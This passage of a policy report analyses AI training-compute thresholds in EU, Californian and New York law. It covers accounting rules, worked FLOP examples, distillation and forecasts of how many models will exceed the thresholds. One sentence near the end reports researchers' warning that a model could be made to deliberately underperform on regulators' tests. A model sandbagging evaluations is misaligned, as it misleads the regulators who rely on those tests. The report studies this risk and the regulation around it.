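When it notifies the Commission, a provider can argue that its model is an exception, for example by submitting benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safety measures have removed the risk, because the law is meant to secure those measures.

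The Commission's standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve. A model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could have been among the world's best in 2023 and well behind them in 2026, so its provider now has a better case for rebutting the presumption that the model has these capabilities. Rebuttal therefore partly corrects for the threshold becoming outdated, but only one model at a time and at the provider's expense.

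The Commission could correct the threshold for everyone with a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the Parliament and member states can block. France and Germany pushed in 2025 for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, according to MLex. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that a document from early 2026 listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

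The delay matters more now that the Commission can enforce the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The amendments that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems did not postpone those for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains.

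California's threshold is ten times higher, and it determines whether the law applies, with no presumption to rebut. According to ZwillGen, SB 53 also requires larger developers to update their safety frameworks every year and protects employees who report dangers. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that the threshold may come to cover too few models, because those from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but it can't change them itself.

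New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The original bill's threshold combined 10²⁶ operations with compute costs above $100 million, while the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California* says an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it. An Illinois bill under consideration in 2025 would have added yearly outside audits, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

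South Korea's act has applied since January 2026. Outside the United States and China, binding duties on model developers are still rare. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that, of the 20 jurisdictions they studied, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

### What goes into the total

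These thresholds depend on a rule for which computing counts, because developers do much more computing than a single training run requires. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. They may also use models to write synthetic data, and they abandon some runs that go badly.

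The AI Act refers to "cumulative" computation, and one of its recitals gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The European Commission's guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the fullest official account of how to count. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models. The Commission still had the July 2025 version of the guidelines on its website in May 2026.

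Under the guidelines, the compute the original provider uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts, even after the model goes on sale, because the Commission treats all of the provider's later development as part of the same model. The compute used to generate private synthetic data also counts, including data the provider discards. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because nobody could reliably tell that data apart from other public data.

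Providers don't have to count compute used for safety tests, exploratory research or failed experiments with synthetic data. The guidelines don't mention abandoned training runs by name, but a run that was useful only for what the engineers learned from it would seem to be excluded too. Compute used to train a separate model that scores the main model's answers doesn't count either.

The computing used to train a parent model counts toward a new model's total if the developer starts from the parent's weights, but not if the new model learns only from the parent's outputs, a technique called distillation. The computing used to generate those outputs may still count, because they may be private synthetic data.

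California's rule is shorter. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes compute for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. That wording doesn't mention synthetic data. A regulator could argue that producing training data is part of training, and a developer could answer that the law lists what to include and omits synthetic data.

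In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose the broadest count, which covers all the compute a developer uses on a project, including abandoned runs and the training of a teacher model for distillation. They argue that a narrower rule gives developers a reason to move work into exempt activities.

### One model with four totals

For many language models, a simple formula gives the pre-training total:

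*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4.2 × 10¹²) = 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is just over the EU threshold before any further training.

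Suppose the developer then applies reinforcement learning, and the model generates a trillion tokens of attempts. Each token takes two operations per parameter, since generating it requires only prediction, so this step takes 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on those tokens takes another 2.4 × 10²⁴, for a total of 3.2 × 10²⁴.

Suppose also that half a trillion of the original training tokens were private synthetic data. An older model of the same size generated five versions of each passage, and the developer kept the best one. Generating all 2.5 trillion tokens took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer had also abandoned an earlier training run after 1.25 trillion tokens, which used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

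| Step (in 10²⁴ FLOP) | Pre-training only | SB 53, read literally | Commission guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Synthetic data | – | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Abandoned run | – | – | – | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **10.1** | **13.3** | **15.3** | **18.3** |

The broadest total is about 80 percent higher than the narrowest. The difference doesn't change the model's legal status, because every total is above 10²⁵ and far below 10²⁶. But if the developer had used seven times as much compute on each step, the California total would be 9.3 × 10²⁵ without synthetic data and 1.07 × 10²⁶ with it. Whether SB 53 applied would then depend on whether synthetic data counts, which the law's wording doesn't settle.

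The EU's tolerance for error can also matter near the threshold. Providers may use any method they believe to be accurate within 30 percent of the figure they report. Without the later steps, the example model has a true total of 1.008 × 10²⁵, and an honest provider could estimate 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, and stay within the margin. The Commission allows this because providers often have to estimate before training is complete. Providers must document their assumptions and keep monitoring the total, so a provider that knows its figure is too low can't rely on the margin.

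Unlike TPP, the FLOP total counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers. Switching to shorter numbers can speed up a training run, but it doesn't change the total. That seems right for a measure of how much training a model has had, but it means that converting a chip's TPP into training compute requires knowing the bit length.

The AI Act also has a much lower threshold. The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. For this threshold, unlike the higher one, providers count only computing that directly updates the parameters, so they exclude the computing used to generate synthetic data. The Commission first proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), but raised the number after deciding that some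 small models it had used for comparison were academic projects that didn't represent the market. A model generally has to meet both the compute and output criteria, so one that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only turn text into speech is not general-purpose.

### When another company modifies the model

Many companies train existing models further, but few would risk it if every small change made them responsible for the whole model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold does not apply to the original provider, which counts all its further training toward its own compute total, however small the amount.

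A company that doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing the original model took must use a third of the relevant legal threshold as its limit, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model. Suppose a company modifies the example model using 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it knows that the original took 15.3 × 10²⁴, its limit is 5.1 × 10²⁴ and it isn't a provider, but if it can't estimate the figure, the limit drops to 3.3 × 10²⁴ and it becomes one. Original developers can therefore impose duties on their customers by keeping the figure secret.

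A more serious gap appears when two companies divide the training. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unrelated company trains it further with 2 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁵, is above the threshold, but the first company stayed below it and the second used less than a third of the original compute. On these numbers, neither has to treat the result as a systemic-risk model. The Commission calls the one-third test indicative, so it could still find the modification significant, and it can designate individual models. But neither company would have a clear duty to notify the Commission.

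California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It counts modifications to an earlier model towards the total, but a developer is a frontier developer only if that same person has used, or intends to use, enough computing to cross the threshold. This protects a small company that fine-tunes a very large open model, but it also lets two unrelated companies split the training of a model without either becoming a frontier developer.

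An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, had a separate rule for large modifications. A model fine-tuned from a covered one would have become a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A fixed number is easier to apply than a fraction of another developer's undisclosed total. But the rule would not have covered the division of work in this example, because it applied only when the original model was already covered.

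### How far outsiders can check the numbers

Outsiders can estimate training compute well when a developer publishes its model's size and the amount of training data. Meta disclosed that its Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR arrives at the same figure.

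Even with published numbers, the formula can give the wrong result. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, because each token passes through only some of its specialised sub-networks. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the parameters in use, which is below the EU threshold, and almost 6 × 10²⁵ for all of them, which is far above it. The lower figure is the right one, since the law concerns operations that actually take place and the Commission offers the formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

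The other common method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At the H800's 16-bit peak, DeepSeek's 2.79 million chip-hours would be 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At a third of that peak, the result matches the estimate from the formula. An outsider who didn't know the share and assumed 20 to 50 percent would get a range from 2 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

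Developers of many leading models publish neither the models' size nor the chip-hours used to train them. The research institute Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of models, considers even its more confident estimates accurate only to within a factor of about three. If it put a model at 2 × 10²⁵, the true figure could plausibly be between 7 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the higher EU threshold of 10²⁵. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch identified at least 201 models above the lower EU threshold of 10²³ and another 126 that might be, so outsiders could not tell whether more than a third of these 327 models exceeded it.

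Such estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, as *The role of compute thresholds* points out, so they tend to understate the totals that the laws use, particularly for models with a lot of reinforcement learning. They are still useful for identifying models far above or below a threshold. Schwab and colleagues relied on outside estimates to place the French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere below California's threshold. But an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three can't show that a developer near the threshold has broken the law, so a regulator needs the developer's own records to show that.

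### Accounting rules that are harder to exploit

Casper and colleagues want developers to keep such records in a form others can audit. An itemised report would list each activity, explain any estimates and justify whatever the developer left out. Casper and colleagues model this on company accounts, in which some estimates are unavoidable but auditors can check how the company made them.

Casper and colleagues criticise the only other public guidelines they found, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. The Forum recommended leaving out abandoned branches of development and calculations that chips repeat to save memory. Casper and colleagues think such exclusions would let developers keep much of their work out of the total. The Commission's later guidelines also exclude the repeated calculations, which seems fairly harmless because repeating a calculation to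 save memory adds nothing to what the model learns.

Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported training cost of under $6 million left out the model that served as its teacher. They conclude that the true cost was much greater, but the size of the omission is uncertain. They identify the teacher as R1, and the released version of R1 was built on V3 with additional training that DeepSeek later put at about $294,000. Abandoned runs and earlier research may account for more of the missing cost than the teacher does.

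One of the main advantages of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training. Counting everything makes that harder, because nobody knows in advance how many runs will fail. Someone also has to decide how much of the research that benefits several models counts towards each. Casper and colleagues accept that such grey areas will remain and rely on the itemised reports to expose questionable choices.

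They propose letting developers leave out resources that others have made freely available, because the computing behind them is often impossible to trace. Regulators could still count anything the same developer had released in, for example, the previous six months, to stop a company from releasing a half-finished model and then treating it as a free resource. Companies that formally work together would count as one developer, which would prevent partners from splitting a training run between them, but unrelated companies could still do so.

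Developers could also exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Otherwise a company just below a threshold would have a reason to skip safety training. But much safety work also makes a model more useful, and companies may present ordinary improvements as safety measures. The Commission's exclusion is narrower: it covers tests, which don't change the model, and any training that changes the model still counts.

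Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost, with either one enough to trigger the law. A developer could lower one total by raising the other, because machine-written data takes a lot of computing but can be cheap, while data written by people is expensive but takes almost no computing. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act required a model to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, so developers could avoid the law by staying under either threshold, as chipmakers could under BIS's 2022 rule. The cost requirement would also have exempted more models as computing became cheaper, since 10²⁶ operations would eventually have cost less than $100 million.

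## How a capable model can stay below a training-compute threshold

Chipmakers stayed below BIS's limits by reducing the property that BIS measured while keeping most of what customers wanted. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that AI developers can't easily do the same, because cutting training compute also makes a model weaker and therefore less dangerous.

### Why less compute should mean less risk

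The argument is that, with a given design and training method, a model trained with less compute makes larger prediction errors, and a model with larger errors is usually less capable. A less capable model can do less harm, because it is less useful to criminals and fewer people rely on it. Getting below the threshold would then also reduce harm, just as fitting the smaller motor in the scooter example took the scooter outside the law and prevented injuries. This would not hold for a threshold based on test scores, because a developer could lower a model's score on one test without making the model much less capable.

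Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although on some of those tasks performance improved again as models grew further. The harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well institutions cope. Some risky models need little compute. AI tools for a single biological task, such as predicting protein structure, generally take about a hundredth of the compute of a general-purpose model, and their abilities depend more on data quality. President Biden's order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but California and New York did not copy that threshold.

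The computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned in 2024 whether compute tracks risk well enough to be a basis for regulation, and warned that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudged the purpose of the thresholds, which they think should select models for a closer look, not decide which safeguards a model needs. Both sides accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They differ mainly over how long it will keep selecting the right models, and Heim and Koessler expected that if it became less reliable, it would do so gradually.

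Their first step also assumes that the design and training method stay the same, but developers change both all the time. Heim and Koessler call this natural progress rather than circumvention, which is a fair answer to the charge that the law is easy to dodge. A company that knew how to get the same ability from a tenth of the compute would use the method anyway, to save money or build something stronger, so the law gives it little extra reason to do so. But the developer's motive makes no difference to public safety, because nobody has to examine a model that falls below the threshold, even if it has the abilities that worried lawmakers.

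### Learning from a larger model

In ordinary pre-training, a model sees a passage of text and learns which token came next. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", which supplies a probability for every token that might have come next. The student therefore learns more from each passage and needs less compute to reach a given level of capability.

In a 2025 article written with contributors from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3 percent of the compute. If that ratio held today, a teacher trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a student with 9 × 10²⁴, just below the EU threshold. But DistilBERT was a small model for interpreting text, and its ratio may not hold for programming or long chains of reasoning. (Google develops models above the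 threshold and so has an interest in the subject, though the article wants better compute measures and doesn't ask lawmakers to abandon them.)

The EU's guidelines leave the teacher's training out of the student's compute total. The teacher in the earlier example, a 400-billion-parameter model, took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train but needs only 0.8 × 10²⁴ to generate a trillion tokens. Training a 40-billion-parameter student on those tokens takes another 0.24 × 10²⁴. The student's official total, which includes generating the tokens, is therefore about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. With the teacher's training included, producing the student took more than ten times that much compute.

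Synthetic data passes on ability in a similar way, except that the student learns from finished text instead of probabilities. Microsoft's small model phi-4 was trained partly on text written by a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, which Epoch describes as a relatively extreme case. An extra quarter makes little difference when legal thresholds are powers of ten. The larger omission is the compute used to train GPT-4o, which no law adds to phi-4's total.

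It is less clear whether a rule that counts "synthetic data generation" covers newer uses of models. For the Chinese model Kimi K2, developers used other models to build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also use models to judge, filter and improve training text.

The Commission also doesn't count the compute used to train reward models, which score a language model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The scores determine which behaviour the training strengthens, so a better reward model can produce a more capable language model from the same number of attempts. OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" and reward models with helping their system reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch calls the investment in reward models substantial but gives no figure, so it is unclear whether counting it would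 move many models across a threshold.

### Reasoning during training and use

The EU and California count the reinforcement learning that trains models to reason in writing before they answer toward their training-compute totals. But every operation counts equally, even though operations used for this reinforcement learning have recently added far more ability than operations used for further pre-training.

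The clearest case is DeepSeek's R1-Zero. It scored 10 percent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, at the start of its reinforcement learning and 71 percent after 8,000 training steps. Epoch estimates that these steps took a fifth as much compute as pre-training the underlying model, V3. DeepSeek's cost figures for R1 and V3 suggest a smaller share. Even if a fifth is right, adding these steps to V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training brings the total to only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU threshold.

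OpenAI's o1 is a similar but weaker example. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent at its highest setting. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 50 to 95 percent. Epoch thinks the reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, but it is guessing that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of o1's extra training from the effect of the much longer chains of reasoning it wrote during the test.

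Training thresholds don't count the computing a model uses to answer questions after training, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, notes that having a model reason at this stage improves its capabilities. A model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, as V3 does, needs about 74 billion operations per token. A chain of reasoning 10,000 tokens long therefore takes about 7 × 10¹⁴ operations, less than an H100 can perform in one second at peak speed. A company with many customers might generate ten billion such answers, which would take more compute than V3's pre-training did, but a person who wants help with one dangerous project may need only a few hundred.

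Tools can also improve a model's performance without additional training compute. In Epoch's comparison, OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes the company's models much more useful for programming by connecting them to external tools and databases.

Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this. They cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and suggest that regulators might leave a roughly tenfold safety margin for future improvements. But they also recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually used only about 1 percent as much. The largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was 14 percent. That advice soon became outdated. Epoch wrote in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had been growing about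 tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pre-training, and could soon make up most of the total. The EU and California were right to count compute used after pre-training as well.

Heim and Koessler's other defence holds up better. Techniques that improve small models can also improve large ones, and some work better on large ones. A small model with good reasoning training may outperform last year's large model but still be less capable than this year's. A compute threshold could then continue to capture the most capable models while missing some that would have been the most capable two years earlier. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the law is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day or any model with a particular dangerous ability.

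### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

If the aim is to cover a particular ability, the threshold drifts as training methods improve. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year. The time it takes to fall tenfold is:

*t* = 1 / log₁₀ *g* years

Researchers disagree widely about *g*. The standard estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about 3 and covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, also directly compared models with similar ability. It found yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, but calls this method "quite unreliable". The highest estimate, 16 to 60, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies the dangers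 of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) bases it on a line drawn through the most compute-efficient models from 2023 to 2025.

| Yearly gain | Where it comes from | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP to become 10²⁵ | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | Top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report* | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ |
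| 10-fold | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1 year | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 10 months | 2.4 × 10²² |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 7 months | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The estimates differ partly because the 3-fold figure covers only pre-training, while MIRI also includes everything developers do afterwards. MIRI measures "catch-up" progress, the speed at which later models reach a level that earlier ones have already reached. That is the relevant speed for a threshold meant to cover a fixed ability. But later models can learn from the outputs of larger ones, so part of the apparent gain may come from the compute used to train those larger models. Some later models may also score well because developers tuned them to the tests, or because test questions leaked into their training data.

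The last column of the table helps check the higher estimates. By Heim and Koessler's arithmetic, a single A100 chip running at peak speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. If the 60-fold rate held for three years, one such chip could train the equivalent of a 10²⁶-operation model in about two and a half weeks. That is very hard to believe, so either the rate can't last or the method overstates it.

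EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. Even at the slowest rate in the table, 3-fold a year, a developer using 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 can train a model as capable as one that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2023. To keep covering models with the same abilities, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is close to the 10²³ FLOP at which it generally starts to consider a model general-purpose.

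Falling compute requirements help leading developers as well as latecomers. Earlier GPT models were each roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that another such step would have taken GPT-5 to 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably trained on less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, including GPQA Diamond.

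So a company's most capable model isn't always the one with the highest total training compute, which could matter for the American laws. Epoch AI had put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that was right and GPT-5 used less, GPT-5 fell below the 10²⁶ threshold that California adopted soon afterwards, even though it was OpenAI's flagship model. But Epoch labels the estimate low-precision, and a true figure twice as high would exceed 10²⁶. Epoch also expected GPT-6 to return to the older pattern.

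### Too many models above the line

Developers' budgets grow while their methods improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the compute used for the most demanding models has increased about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, but it misses small models with abilities that once required a large training run.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will be above each threshold. They started with the world's total computing for AI. One source suggested that it would grow 3.4-fold a year and another 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced a median of about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40 percent of this computing would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided the training compute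 among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent went to models at least a tenth the size of the largest.

This calculation depends heavily on the largest model's share of the year's training compute. If it uses half, few others can come close to it, but if it uses a twentieth, there could be 20 models of that size. Kumar and Manning varied the share between those limits, ran the calculation 1,000 times and reported the middle 90 percent of the results.

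| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, median (90% interval) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Counts up to 2025 fit the forecast reasonably well. Epoch had found 24 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024 and about 30 by April 2025. Its list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33, plus 22 that are probably below the threshold but that Epoch couldn't rule out. If the count kept growing as it did in that half-year, it would reach about 42 by the end of 2025, close to the forecast's median of 45. The tens of new models that Bertuzzi mentioned in April 2026 would fit the median increase of 32 for that year.

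A separate projection gives similar results for the higher threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses investment in the largest training run to project around 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24. Its median projection by 2030 is 235 models, with 61 if investment levels off and 528 if it booms. The two projections aren't fully independent because both rely on Epoch's database of notable models.

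Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90 percent interval. They regard this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which include the test years. The agreement with 2024 is a better test, although they had set the size of that year's largest model to match the data.

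The forecast could also overstate or understate the number of models the EU must supervise. It includes models that developers may offer only in China and video generators that may not be general-purpose, but the database omits less prominent models, and neither projection counts modified versions separately. The totals are cumulative, so by 2028 they will include many old models that few people still use. On the median forecast, 48 models would cross 10²⁵ during 2028.

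The number of companies may matter more to regulators than the number of models. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. In a statement included in the collection *AI Act Documents*, they doubt that the threshold will keep fitting that group. The 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers, so the number was still within that range in mid-2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the models. If the number of models per developer stayed the same, 165 models would mean 60 developers.

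As hardware gets cheaper, many more start-ups could afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run that costs $14 million today would cost about $3.5 million in a little over four years.

The European Commission said on its website in 2026 that the threshold was "currently under review". Whether it should rise or fall depends partly on the law's purpose. If the purpose is to cover every model with certain dangerous abilities, better training methods are a reason to lower it. If the purpose is to cover the most advanced models, as the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, larger training runs are a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler add that a given ability may become less dangerous as society adapts, or more dangerous if it helps attackers more than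 defenders. They conclude that efficiency gains set an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall, and that it may not need to fall at all.

Epoch doubts that updating the threshold will be enough. Periodic updates could account for improvements in pre-training, but developers now divide their compute among many activities whose effects on a model's abilities nobody understands well. A new number corrects for drift but not for misfit, because it can't make operations spent on reasoning count for more than operations spent on pre-training.

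### Why the largest developers remain covered

None of this would make it easy for a leading developer to stay below the EU threshold. Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok-3, released in February 2025, with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 46 times the EU threshold and nearly five times California's. If efficiency tripled every year, a model like Grok-3 would need less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about three and a half years. By then, xAI's rivals would have used the same improvements to build something much stronger. Heim and Koessler's argument works well for a company in this position, because staying below the EU threshold would mean giving up years of progress.

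A training-compute threshold works less well for companies just behind the leaders. A developer that needs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a competitive model has to halve its training compute to get below the EU threshold, and distillation or better reasoning training could make up for the reduction. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP also works less well, because even OpenAI's flagship may have been close to it.

The other main reply, which Heim and Koessler gave to Hooker, is that crossing a threshold only starts an inquiry. They compare it with American rules on contaminated land, where officials first check whether a chemical exceeds a set concentration and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does. They want developers to be able to drop unnecessary precautions if tests show that a model is harmless.

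This deals with over-inclusion but not with dangerous models below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can partly address those by designating a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users or the quality of its training data, but somebody has to notice the model first.

### Has anyone stayed below on purpose?

DeepSeek has shown that a developer can train a capable model below a threshold, but it is much harder to show that a developer did so to escape the law. Yew and colleagues hypothesise that companies could respond to the EU threshold by distilling large models into smaller ones, or by relying on small models that perform as well as large ones. They add that decentralised training could make a model's total training compute very hard to measure. Like Heim and Koessler, they also warn that a developer might have a model deliberately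 underperform on the tests that regulators use alongside compute.

Widespread avoidance should leave a cluster of models just below the threshold, like the cars that bunched at Japan's weight limits. Neither Epoch nor Kumar and Manning report such a cluster, but their data would be unlikely to reveal one. When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, Epoch often has to infer it from test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴, and 2.0 × 10²⁵ for one of Meta's Llama 3 models, trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴. Both models were a little below the EU threshold but were estimated to be above it, and errors of this size could hide a real cluster.

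Epoch's list also provides little evidence of how companies behave now, because it ends in mid-2025 and the EU's duties for these models began that August. Six models on the list have estimated totals between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. A company trying to avoid the law would have stayed below it, but these developers had no duties to avoid when they released their models.

The known reasons for training smaller models are commercial or practical. DeepSeek was short of advanced chips. Meta trained the smaller versions of Llama 4 with the help of a larger model, Behemoth, and Epoch says this approach is generally appealing because small models are fast and cheap to run. OpenAI's turn away from very large pre-training runs may have followed disappointment with GPT-4.5. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming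 than a smaller model from Anthropic and saw this as "a big disaster".

All of these reasons would exist without a threshold, so avoidance is difficult to prove in a single case. A company trying to escape regulation may train the same model as one that just wants a cheap model. Regulators could learn more by collecting developers' own compute records for many models and comparing those from before and after August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. If the totals started to cluster just below 10²⁵ only after that date, commercial reasons alone would be unlikely to explain it.

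## Drafting methods that narrow the gap and what they cost

If a cluster of models appeared just below 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission could lower the threshold, but developers could then aim just below the new one. Tax authorities, bank supervisors and export agencies have dealt with similar behaviour for decades. Their methods range from penalising people who design around a definition to giving officials power over items outside it.

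### Disregarding contrived arrangements

Tax drafters have the longest experience with avoidance, partly because rearranging a transaction costs far less than redesigning a chip. The UK's general anti-abuse rule of 2013 applies only if it is reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of an arrangement's main purposes. That condition alone would cover a lot of ordinary planning, so the arrangement must also be abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Under this "double reasonableness" test, a judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable can apply the rule only if nobody could reasonably disagree.

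One consideration under the *General anti-abuse rule* in the Finance Act 2013 is whether a scheme's results fit the principles and policy objectives of the tax provisions it uses. *Finance Act 2013, Section 211* (2013) puts the burden of proof on the tax authority, HMRC, which must also show that its correction of the tax bill is just and reasonable.

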